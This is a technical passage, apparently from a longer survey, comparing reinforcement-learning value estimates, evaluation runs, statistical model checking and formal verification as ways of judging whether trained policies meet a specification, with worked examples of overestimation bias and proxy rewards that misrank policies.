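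For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and five actions, the bias is 0.067. Ties between actions are the worst case. If the best action leads by more than $2\epsilon$, the errors can't change which action has the highest estimate, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to come close to the worst case, because many moves lead to about equally good places, and board games to have less bias, because few moves are good.

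A bias of 0.067 sounds harmless, but the inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the states before it, where another maximum adds to it. If every state has tied actions and fresh errors, the bias $b$ settles where

$$b = \gamma\left(b + \epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right),$$

which gives $b = 6.6$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. In a task that pays 1 at the goal and nothing else, no return can exceed 1. That is an extreme case, since it leaves out the real rewards that pull estimates back towards the truth. Still, in one of their less successful set-ups, Thrun and Schwartz often saw learned values exceed their targets by 10 or more, although the highest possible reward was 1.

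Thrun and Schwartz's analysis is also a problem for the view that value equals satisfaction, because the rewards built from specifications need a discount factor close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the values of two neighbouring states on the way to a goal differ by less than 0.001, so tiny errors can reverse their order. For a route of 60 steps with five actions at each step, the errors have to stay below about 0.0094 even at the most favourable discount factor, about 0.983. Thrun and Schwartz also measured how often a simulated robot reached its goal from 20 test positions, and their best learner failed completely at $\gamma = 0.98$, the highest discount factor they tried. Later methods such as DQN have learned well at 0.99, so the discount factor at which learning fails depends on how accurate the critic is.

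### Estimates next to real returns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) compared DQN's value estimates with the returns it actually collected, which the 2013 work had not done. They trained DQN on 49 Atari games and averaged its value estimates over test phases of 125,000 steps. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted return it collected from each state it visited. The two averages would agree if the estimates were unbiased, but DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts.

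Value estimates can be too high and still be useful for choosing between policies. In Pong, DQN slightly overestimated its value but still played optimally. If the error is the same for every action, the actions stay in the same order, so the agent behaves as it would with perfect estimates. The results on Asterix and Wizard of Wor are harder to reconcile with the practitioner's view. In both games, the estimates rose so high that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates rose. A developer who chose the network with the highest $\bar Q$ would therefore have chosen one that scored poorly.

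The usual remedy for this bias is to choose the action with one set of estimates and take its value from another. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced this double estimator. In the example with two actions worth 0.5, the second set's errors are independent of the first's, so its estimate for whichever action looks best in the first set averages 0.5 and is unbiased.

When the actions differ in value, the double estimator can underestimate the maximum. Suppose the true values are 0.5 and 0.4, with errors of 0.1 up or down as before. A single set of estimates gives an average maximum of 0.525, which is 0.025 too high. With the double estimator, the first set selects the worse action a quarter of the time, so the average is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.475$, which is 0.025 too low.

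DQN already keeps a second network, a copy of the first that it refreshes every 10,000 steps to keep the targets stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as the second estimator and called the result Double DQN. Its estimates came much closer to the real returns, and it also played better. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. In Asterix, the score rose from about 6,000 to 15,150.

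Double DQN's two estimators are far from independent, because one is an old copy of the other and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 games. It still overestimated values in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge, where the 2015 agents averaged zero points. Their algorithm trains two estimators on different samples of the agent's experience and uses each to compute the other's targets. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47.

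The same experiments are evidence against the idea that more accurate values mean better policies. In the main version of the algorithm, the two estimators share most of a network. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each its own network, overestimation fell much further, often into underestimation, but the overall gain over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. Giving the separate networks separate stores of experience lowered the estimates further and made play substantially worse.

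### Ranking policies that nobody has run

The claim matters most when running the candidates is expensive or dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's treatment histories, and the developer has to choose a policy before any of them has acted in the world. Estimating a policy's value from records that a different policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. One common method, fitted Q-evaluation, freezes the candidate policy $\pi$ and trains a fresh critic for it with the target

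$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

The target uses the next action the candidate policy would take, so it contains no maximum. The fresh critic also has different errors from the critic used to train the policy, so it is somewhat like the second estimator in double Q-learning.

Researchers judge such rankings mainly by two numbers. Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order, around 0 if the order is random and $-1$ if it is reversed. Regret is the true value of the best policy minus that of the policy with the highest estimate. The invented figures below show how the two can diverge.

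| Policy | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| D | 0.80 | 3.3 |
| E | 0.95 | 3.0 |

As frequencies, the estimates are nonsense. As a ranking, they are nearly perfect, since only D and E have swapped places. With $d_i$ as the difference between a policy's true and estimated rank,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24} = 0.9.$$

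But the developer picks D, and the regret is 0.15. If these values come from a 0/1 reward for meeting the specification, the developer deploys a policy that fails in 20% of episodes when one that fails in 5% was available. A developer who could test the top two would find E. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* recommends that kind of two-stage selection, in which the estimates only have to produce a good shortlist.

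In 2021, Fu and colleagues released DOPE, a standard set of tests for off-policy evaluation. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it contains policies of widely varying quality, saved at many stages of training, and scores each method on absolute error, rank correlation and regret. Absolute error is for people who want the value itself, and the other two measures are for people who want to choose between policies. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses it to compare its estimates with those of fitted Q-evaluation and four other classic methods. It describes a 2024 method, which learns a model of the environment and evaluates the policy in that model, as the state of the art.

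Paine and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested almost exactly the practitioner's claim. They trained many policies offline with three algorithms and ranked them by the critic's average value at the start states, using either the critic from training or a fresh one from fitted Q-evaluation. For behaviour cloning and critic-regularised regression, which keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, the fresh critic's ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks, and the regret was often close to zero. Policies trained with the third algorithm, D4PG, which does not keep the policy close to the data, were harder to rank, and the correlation was quite low on a set of difficult locomotion tasks.

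The likely reason is the overestimation described above, which goes uncorrected in offline training. An agent that learns by acting eventually tries an action it overrates and sees the result. An offline agent gets no such feedback, so a policy that strays from the records can settle on the actions whose values are most inflated. The fresh critic ranked policies better than the training critic throughout, which fits this explanation, but it still ranked them poorly in the hardest case. D4PG's policies were hard to rank on those tasks, which made the pooled set of policies from all three algorithms hard to rank too. Developers have to rank a pooled set like this when they are choosing an algorithm as well as its settings.

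*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan et al., 2019) evaluates a critic as a classifier, rather than by the size of its values, on tasks that end in success or failure. A critic scores well if it values the steps of successful episodes above a threshold without also valuing most other steps above it. The threshold is chosen to give each critic its best score, so a critic that overrates every action by 5 scores the same as one that is exactly right. A variant called SoftOPC uses the values themselves instead of a threshold. Both methods can evaluate a critic trained on a hand-designed proxy reward, as long as the final test is success or failure, so they come closer than most alternatives to measuring whether a policy meets a specification.

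In Paine and colleagues' experiments, however, ranking policies by the critic's value at the start states worked better than ranking them by SoftOPC, as measured by both correlation and regret. Irpan and colleagues derived SoftOPC only for binary rewards, so it may have been at a disadvantage on tasks with graded rewards.

Selecting policies by value with fitted Q-evaluation means training another network and choosing its size, learning rate and other settings, a practical difficulty that a correlation doesn't reveal. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. They designed a selection method without such settings that worked on Atari and other tasks with a short list of possible actions. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the critics were too poor, so they had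 to add off-policy evaluation back. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) observes that most papers on offline learning avoid the problem by reporting results for the best settings. Finding those settings requires running the policies, so a developer who can't run them should expect worse results than the published ones.

A recent success comes from bus-holding control, where a controller decides how long each bus waits at a stop so that buses don't bunch together. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies on records of buses that ran without such control, and selects among them by the critic's average value in the last round of training. The critic's values rise with the return the policies actually earned, and the policies fall into two clear groups, good and bad. The values were accurate enough to separate these groups. Distinguishing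 the best policy in the good group from the second best takes more precision, which is important if a few percentage points of reliability matter.

### Critics that predict success

With an undiscounted 0/1 reward, any critic's prediction is an estimate of the probability of success. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) wanted that estimate for tasks whose rewards don't take this simple form. They train language agents, large language models that act over many steps, for example by shopping on a simulated website or doing chores in a text-based household.

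First they tested how well an ordinary critic ranks actions. They stopped an episode partway, sampled several possible next actions, and played each one out several times to see which led to higher returns. Then they checked how often the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order. It did so fairly well near the end of an episode, but far from the end its accuracy approached chance. The critic could still predict returns to some extent even when it couldn't distinguish better actions from worse ones. The practitioner's view relies on accurate ranking, though this test compared single actions within an episode rather than whole policies.

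Their remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, $P$, which predicts the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. It learns this from the outcome of each episode, $S = 1$ for success and $S = 0$ for failure. An action then gets credit according to how much it raises $P$. The method also checks how far to trust $P$, with two scores computed from $N$ predictions in the current batch:

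$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (P_n - S_n)^2, \qquad \text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S-P)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

BS is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in probability forecasts. EV is the explained variance, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions account for. If 60% of the episodes succeed, a forecaster who always says 0.6 has a Brier score of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. SCALE uses that as the reference and multiplies the credit from $P$ by

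$$c = \left(1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{0.24}\right)\times \text{EV},$$

with both factors kept between 0 and 1.

The two factors correspond to different meanings of "predict". Suppose the predictions are right on average and $\operatorname{Var}(S-P) = 0.12$. Then BS is 0.12, both factors are 0.5 and $c$ is 0.25. Raising every prediction by 0.2 leaves their order and EV unchanged, but BS rises to $0.12 + 0.2^2 = 0.16$, the first factor drops to a third, and $c$ falls to 0.17. A constant bias therefore doesn't affect the explained variance, just as it doesn't matter to the practitioner, but it does worsen the Brier score. Liu and colleagues use the scores to regulate training, and report gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate. A developer could use the same scores to decide whether to trust the average of $P$ as a success rate, at least under training conditions.

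Their results also include both success rate and average task score, which gives partial credit. On WebShop, the shopping task, the two measures ranked prompting and training methods for one small language model in the same order, from the simplest prompt to the better training methods. But they ranked different models differently. The small model with a prompting method called Reflexion had an average score of 55.8 and succeeded in 21.9% of episodes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, had a lower score of 42.5 but succeeded in 35.9%. As in the offline experiments, the average was a better guide among similar candidates than among dissimilar ones.

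### Training curves against separate evaluation runs

Many developers choose between policies by the training curve, without using the critic's value estimates. Unlike those estimates, the curve consists of returns the agent actually collected. Gros and colleagues tested this practice in the comparison of training and evaluation curves described earlier, on three tasks: Racetrack, a driving game on a grid; MinigridSafe, a navigation task; and Half Cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot.

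Gros and colleagues compared the three forms in which papers usually publish training curves: the smoothed curve of a single run, the mean of several runs with a confidence interval, and the mean with a band from the lowest run to the highest. Runs differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They used Racetrack and MinigridSafe for the single-run comparison. For the other two, they trained with ten seeds, using MinigridSafe and Half Cheetah for the confidence interval and MinigridSafe and Racetrack for the band.

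With ten seeds, the training curve's interval mostly missed both the average of the ten policies and the best of them. An interval for the mean of ten runs isn't supposed to contain the best run, but missing it is a problem in practice because people deploy the best run. The miss on the average is more revealing because both curves describe the same ten runs on the same task. The researchers also found that the band from lowest to highest provided no insight into performance.

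Each of the causes the researchers name (exploration, a changing policy and few samples) can have a large effect. If the warehouse cart has a 0.1% chance per step of hitting a shelf because of a random move, about 18% of its 200-step training episodes end in a crash, even if it never crashes with exploration switched off. A curve smoothed over the last 100 episodes roughly describes the policy of 50 episodes ago, so it is too pessimistic while the agent improves and too optimistic after it gets worse. With 20 episodes and a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

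For choosing a policy, the timing of the peak matters more than the height of the curve. On Racetrack and MinigridSafe, the policies at the training peaks were inferior, which is direct evidence against the practitioner's claim that value estimates are accurate enough to choose between policies. However, this evidence rests mainly on two training runs. Both curves also plot return, so the experiment doesn't measure how often either policy met a specification.

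The highest point of a noisy curve tends to overestimate the policy's true mean return because, like the target in Q-learning, it is a maximum over noisy estimates. If 100 saved policies were equally good and each had a measured mean return with a standard error of 5 points, the policy with the highest measured return would appear about 12 points better than it is, on average. As in Q-learning, the solution is to separate selection from measurement, here by selecting the policy with one set of episodes and measuring it with another. Evaluation curves need this precaution as well, although using more episodes per point reduces the bias.

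Gros and colleagues rarely found the training curve good enough. When they did, it either differed negligibly from the evaluation curve or had a peak that yielded a policy about as good as the best. Their three tasks are too few to establish how rare such cases are elsewhere. They argue for evaluating anyway because a developer who has only the training curve can't tell whether it is good enough. Evaluating after every learning step, as they did, takes a lot of computation and may be impractical on some tasks, so they recommend evaluating at regular intervals during training and again at the end.

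## The view that satisfaction must be measured or proved directly

Evaluation episodes run separately from training can measure both a policy's mean return and how often it meets the specification. Those who doubt that value predicts satisfaction would judge the policy by that frequency, or by a proof that it meets the specification, and use reward only for training.

The driving game Racetrack shows why proponents of this view don't use the reward to judge whether a policy meets its specification. A car on a grid changes its velocity by at most one unit in each direction per step and has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so each action fails with a probability of 20%. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) gave the agent a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and between $-50$ and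 $-20$ for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99. They chose these values because the agent learned well with them, not to express how many crashes would be acceptable. With a harsher penalty, the trained agent stood still or drove in circles, and with a milder one it tended to crash quickly.

### Freezing the policy and counting

Statistical model checking estimates a satisfaction probability from sampled episodes. Deep statistical model checking, which the same group introduced in 2020, applies this method to a neural network. The developer freezes the network and lets it choose every action, so the only remaining randomness comes from the environment. The developer then runs $n$ independent episodes, checks whether each one satisfies the specification, and reports the fraction that do, with a confidence interval. The method uses only the action the network returns for each state, so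 the developer doesn't need to look inside the network.

For each of three Racetrack maps, Gros and colleagues tested the policy with the highest return. They estimated its probability of ever crashing and its probability of reaching the goal without a crash, with the car starting at rest in each cell of the map. The estimates, which they drew as heat maps, were within 0.01 at 95% confidence. On the smallest map, the crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the track.

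On one of the larger tracks, the mean return and the overall probability of reaching the goal both rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. But the heat maps also showed that the probability fell below 0.25 in an area near the start of the track. A developer who chose the policy with the highest return would have chosen the later one. The project page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes a follow-up method that runs such tests at regular intervals during training and concentrates further training on the weak regions.

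Sampling works well in large environments because it doesn't need to store or visit every state. When Gros and colleagues refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of episodes needed per starting cell barely grew. The policy's quality affected that number more. Bad policies nearly always crash and good ones nearly always arrive, so both are quick to assess. Middling policies need more episodes because their outcomes vary. The heat maps still took a lot of computation, since they require a separate test for every cell, and the scaling study took 158,377 hours of processing.

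### How many clean episodes are enough

The difficult case is a policy that almost never fails. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p_u$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. After 1,000 clean episodes, the developer can claim a violation rate below 0.3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one violation with at least 95% probability. To claim a rate below one violation in a million episodes, the developer needs about 3 million clean episodes. At five minutes per run, the warehouse cart would have to drive continuously for more than 28 years.

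When some episodes do fail, the exact bound is the rate at which seeing $k$ or fewer violations has a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_u^i(1-p_u)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For one violation, this gives about $4.7/n$, so a single crash in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%.

A test that allows no violations is also much harder to pass than the requirement suggests. A policy that violates its specification in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a third of the rate a 0.3% limit allows, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a violation. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a violation rate of about 0.005%. A policy may therefore fail the test only because the test was too short.

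### Intervals that claim too much

The textbook interval for a proportion relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many samples is approximately normally distributed. With $\hat p$ as the observed violation rate, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If $\hat p = 0$, the interval has no width at all, and it seems to show that violations are impossible. This happens in practice. When Gros and colleagues tested their grid-navigation agent with PyDSMC, the tool judged the estimated collision probability precise enough after 1,000 episodes and printed an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. If those 1,000 episodes contained no collision, an exact interval at that point would have run from 0 to 0.37%. (It is wider than the 0.3% bound because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.)

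Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, judge methods for computing confidence intervals by their coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true value over many repetitions of the test. They call a method sound if its coverage reaches the stated confidence for every possible true probability. The normal approximation reaches it only on average over all probabilities, and its failures near 0 and 1 are the ones that matter for safety. If a policy violates its specification in 0.1% of episodes, about 37% of 1,000-episode tests will contain no violations. In those tests the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

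The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson, which uses the binomial sum above for each of its two ends, is sound for any number of episodes. Another sound option, the Okamoto or Hoeffding bound, gives the number of episodes for a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ and error probability $\delta$ in advance:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, $n$ is 18,445 runs. Budde and colleagues recommend the exact interval, which needs roughly half as many runs even in its worst case. PyDSMC offers the exact interval but defaults to the normal interval, which needed about half as many runs as the exact one in the tool's experiments.

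All these guarantees assume that the developer fixes the number of episodes beforehand, but in practice people watch the results come in and stop when they look good. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in most earlier tools that estimate the best achievable probability in an environment with unknown transition probabilities. The tools sampled, computed an interval, and sampled again if it was too wide, but they used the full error allowance for each interval. The chances of error add up across the intervals, and Kueffner and colleagues argue that this invalidates the tools' correctness proofs.

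Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value however long the test runs. The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% allowed chance of error among the looks at the data, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. Kueffner and colleagues developed more efficient constructions, and their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

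Retraining creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests up to 20 policies in turn, each with a true violation rate of 0.3%, and deploys the first one that completes 1,000 episodes without a violation. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The policy that passes needs a fresh test, as does one picked at the peak of a training curve.

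### Approval after a finite test

A confidence interval doesn't give the probability that this particular policy is good enough. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, calculate that probability for simulated aircraft-like landers. Their specification requires the lander to touch down close enough to the target, with both legs in contact and with its speeds and pitch angle within set limits. The unknown satisfaction probability $p$ starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the developer believes before testing. Jiang and Yang use the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $S$ safe landings and $F$ unsafe ones, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

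$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+F).$$

The quantity that decides approval is the posterior probability that $p$ reaches the required level $p_0$:

$$q = \Pr(p \ge p_0 \mid \text{data}).$$

With $p_0 = 0.95$, Jiang and Yang approve a controller if $q$ is at least 0.95, reject it if $q$ is at most 0.05, and otherwise continue testing, up to 100 episodes.

Jiang and Yang point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 are both perfect records but don't justify the same confidence. For a perfect record, the formula reduces to $q = 1 - 0.95^{\,n+1}$. Ten landings give 0.43, so the controller needs more testing, while 200 give 0.99997, so it passes. A controller with a perfect record needs at least 58 landings to pass. The exact binomial bound would require 59, so the choice between the two statistical schools makes little difference here.

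The prior makes more difference when the developer knows something in advance. A prior of $\text{Beta}(60,1)$, which is like having already seen 59 safe landings, gives $q = 0.954$ before any testing. That is reasonable if the 59 landings took place under comparable conditions, but otherwise the approval rests on an assumption.

Jiang and Yang applied the rule to ten saved stages of a controller trained with the learning algorithm PPO and two trained with another, SAC. The last PPO controller landed safely in 95.7% of episodes, so a developer who only compared that rate with the 95% requirement would have approved it. Its $q$ was only 0.573, the value the formula gives for 96 safe landings out of 100, and the verdict after 100 episodes was to continue testing. The better SAC controller passed, with a success rate of 99% and a $q$ of 0.9645. Nine of the other ten controllers failed, most of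 them after about 30 episodes, so the rule saved a lot of testing on weak candidates.

Jiang and Yang report that the successful SAC controller passed at episode 74, which doesn't quite match the stated rule. Under that rule, a controller with no failures passes at episode 58 and one with a single failure passes at episode 92. The final $q$ is correct for 99 safe landings in 100, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the controller passed.

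Checking after every episode also makes false approvals more likely here. A controller whose true success rate is just below 95% passes if it has no failures in the first 58 episodes, which has a probability of 5.1%. It also passes if it has exactly one failure in those 58 and none in the next 34, which adds 2.7 percentage points. The rule therefore approves such a controller almost 8% of the time. This doesn't contradict the posterior, which describes the average over all the controllers that are plausible under the prior, but a regulator who wants at most 5% false approvals for any inadequate controller would need a stricter rule. Jiang and Yang leave measuring false-approval rates to future work.

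### Proving that no violation can happen

Testing cannot rule out a violation, however many episodes pass without one. Formal verification is meant to do so by analyzing whole sets of states instead of single episodes. Reachability analysis, the most direct version for this purpose, starts with the set of all permitted start states. It computes limits on the actions the policy could choose anywhere in that set, then limits on the states those actions could lead to, and repeats this for each step. If these sets never overlap the unsafe region, no episode in the model can violate the specification within the steps analyzed.

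The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, because exact sets are too complicated to track. For example, a cart might start at a position $x$ within 1 metre of the centre of a straight track, with walls 5 metres from the centre on either side. At each step its policy moves it by $u = -0.5x$, which halves its distance from the centre, so after four steps it is at most 6.25 centimetres away. An analysis that keeps only a range for each quantity starts with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $u$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so it computes that the next position, $x + u$, lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. The ranges don't record that $u$ always points towards the centre. The computed range grows by half at each step and extends 5.06 metres either side of the centre after four steps, so the analysis cannot rule out a collision, even though the cart is never more than 1 metre from the centre.

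An alarm of this kind doesn't prove that a violation can happen until someone finds a real start state that leads to it. The usual response is to split the start region into smaller pieces and analyse each one separately. Two pieces are enough to rule out a violation by the cart for four steps, but 20 steps require 666 pieces, and each further step multiplies the number by about 1.5. Adding state variables multiplies it again. Splitting each of six variables into ten pieces, for example, gives a million boxes. Better tools use linear bounds that preserve the relation between $x$ and $u$, and they would solve this example exactly. However, a neural network has many units whose response changes slope at some point, and each of these changes makes the bounds looser.

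Exact methods consider both sides of the bend in each unit's activation function. The Racetrack networks of Gros and colleagues had two hidden layers of 64 such units, which allows up to $2^{128}$ combinations of sides. Solvers can skip most of these, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most verification tools check a single decision. They can prove, for example, that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses "forward" as long as sensor noise stays within a stated limit. These tools are mature and work directly on trained policies. But a policy that passes this check at every step can still violate its specification through small errors that accumulate over an episode. Only three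 of the tools listed in the survey check several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. There are also no standard benchmarks for checks over several steps, so nobody can compare the methods precisely.

In a random environment, a policy often can't be guaranteed never to violate its specification, so it is more useful to prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) computes such limits by grouping states according to simple conditions, such as $x + y \le 1$. The grouped model includes every transition that the policy can produce from any state in a group, so the model's highest possible probability of a violation is an upper limit on the policy's.

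If the probability is above the limit, the alarm may again be false. Two routes to an unsafe state might each have a probability of 0.1 but begin in different start states of the same group. The grouped model adds the two probabilities to get 0.2, although no real start state has a risk above 0.1. The algorithm then introduces a condition that separates the two start states and tries again.

Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of task and policy, with 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. The tasks were puzzles and a small transport problem. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, which is far smaller than the networks that control most robots. The analysis finished in 16 cases, and in ten of those it proved that the probability of a violation from the worst start state is at least 0.95. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it took about two hours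 to prove that this probability lies between 0.17 and 0.19. In ten of the unfinished cases, the analysis had established only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 1. General-purpose model checkers solved just one of the 32 cases.

### What counting and proof depend on

The success rate from statistical model checking is also an estimate of value under the undiscounted 0/1 reward, so people who want to derive the reward from the specification and people who want to count successes are trying to estimate the same number. They disagree about whether a critic's prediction or a training curve is good enough evidence for it. A practitioner can reply that training already produces the critic's prediction, whereas counting successes can take many more episodes. A developer needs about 2,300 episodes with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 99% and a 98% success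 rate at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many episodes is easy in a fast simulator but hard in a hospital or a warehouse.

A success rate also holds only for the distribution of episodes on which it was measured. Gros and colleagues tested a Racetrack policy on a road where actions failed 50% of the time instead of 20%, and used an exact model checker to compute the best success rates any policy could achieve under those conditions. The network matched those rates near the goal line but fell well short elsewhere. The earlier test was still correct for 20% noise. Jiang and Yang likewise say that their verdicts hold only for the winds, sensor errors and start positions they simulated. Running more episodes in the same simulator narrows the interval around the estimated success rate but doesn't make the simulator more realistic.

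A proof requires a model of what every action can do, though not of how often each start state occurs. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real machines face disturbances and changing conditions. If the model of the warehouse cart assumes that the brakes always work within half a second, a proof that the cart never crashes doesn't apply once worn brakes take longer. Allowing for slower brakes in the model makes the proof more useful, but it also enlarges the sets of reachable states, which leads to more false alarms.

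Neither testing nor formal proof can detect a mistake in the specification. The landing specification checks the craft only at the moment of touchdown. If a lander always touched down within every limit but tipped over a second later, it would count as safe in all 200 test episodes and in a formal proof for the same specification.

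## Whether the reward ranks policies as the specification does

A developer can judge a finished policy without using the reward, by counting successes or proving a bound. The reward still determines which policy the developer tests, because the learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase value. Part (b) of the gap, the difference between true value and satisfaction in training conditions, therefore matters most when it makes the ranking of policies by value differ from their ranking by satisfaction. If some unreliable policies have higher values than reliable ones, a better learning algorithm can make the deployed agent less reliable.

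### Why designers reward something other than success

The 0/1 reward ranks every policy as the specification does, but an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of 12 moves, with four possible moves at each step. An agent that moves at random succeeds on average once in $4^{12}$ (about 17 million) episodes. In 2 million episodes, it has an 11% chance of at least one success.

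Bacchiani encountered this problem with two published grid tasks, the first with bombs and the second with a moving enemy, in which the agent has to visit coloured cells in a set order. With the 0/1 reward, none of 28 training runs on the first grid and none of 11 on the second produced a satisfying policy, even in checks of up to 2 million episodes. The tasks' original rewards did no better. With a graded reward for getting closer to satisfying the formula, all 39 runs succeeded within 3,000 episodes.

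That graded reward is a proxy, but it keeps the order of policies exactly right. It adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where the potential $\Phi$ measures how close a state is to success. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the last one minus the first. Let $\Phi$ equal $a$ at the end of every satisfying episode and a lower number $b$ at the end of every violating one. Without a discount, the value is then

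$$J_{\text{shaped}} = b - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)] + (1 + a - b)\,P_{\text{sat}}.$$

The start states don't depend on the policy, so the value rises in a straight line with the satisfaction probability.

The condition on the final potential is easy to break. Suppose the warehouse cart earns 1 for arriving, plus the fraction of the route it has covered. Policy A arrives in 60% of episodes and otherwise never leaves the rack. Policy B arrives in 40% and otherwise stops nine tenths of the way along. Their values are

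$$0.6 \times 2 = 1.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 1.34,$$

so the less reliable policy has the higher value. Taking the progress reward back at the end of every failed episode would change the values to 1.2 and 0.8 and restore the order. A designer who adds a progress bonus because it speeds up learning may not notice that this correction is missing.

### Goals and crashes on the Racetrack

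Gros, Groß and colleagues, who developed deep statistical model checking (DSMC), also used the Racetrack game to study a proxy reward in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), the journal extension of a 2021 conference paper. They wanted the car to reach the goal line as reliably as possible, but ruled out rewarding only reaching the goal because that reward is too sparse for a large state space. Reward shaping, which adds potentials to the reward, can in principle preserve the best policy, but they note that it isn't always possible and can take substantial manual work for each task.

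The group's reward was 100 for reaching the goal, $-50$ for a crash, $-5$ for standing still and 0 for any other step, with a discount factor of 0.99. As in its other Racetrack work, the group picked the values with which the agent learned best.

Ignore the discount for a moment, and take a policy whose episodes always end at the goal or in a wall and that never stands still. If it reaches the goal with probability $p$, its value is

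$$100p - 50(1-p) = 150p - 50.$$

Among policies of this type, the reward gives the same ranking as the specification. But a policy that reaches the goal in 30% of episodes has a value of $-5$, while a policy that drives in circles until time runs out has a value of 0 and never reaches the goal. Circling has the higher value whenever the other policy's probability $p$ of reaching the goal is below one third.

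A harsher penalty makes the reversal worse. For a crash penalty of $c$, the break-even point is $p = c/(100+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 100 and 90% for a penalty of 900. Early in training, almost every policy is below the break-even point, which helps explain why agents trained with harsh penalties learned to drive in circles. Circling would not be a failure if the specification only required the car to avoid crashes.

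The reward can also misrank competent policies. Suppose it gives 100 for reaching the goal, $-50$ for crashing and 0 for running out of time. Policy A reaches the goal in 80% of episodes and crashes in the rest, so its undiscounted value is $80 - 10 = 70$. Policy B reaches the goal in 75% of episodes and runs out of time in the rest, so its value is 75. B has the higher value although A reaches the goal more often, because A's crashes lower its value by more than its extra successes raise it.

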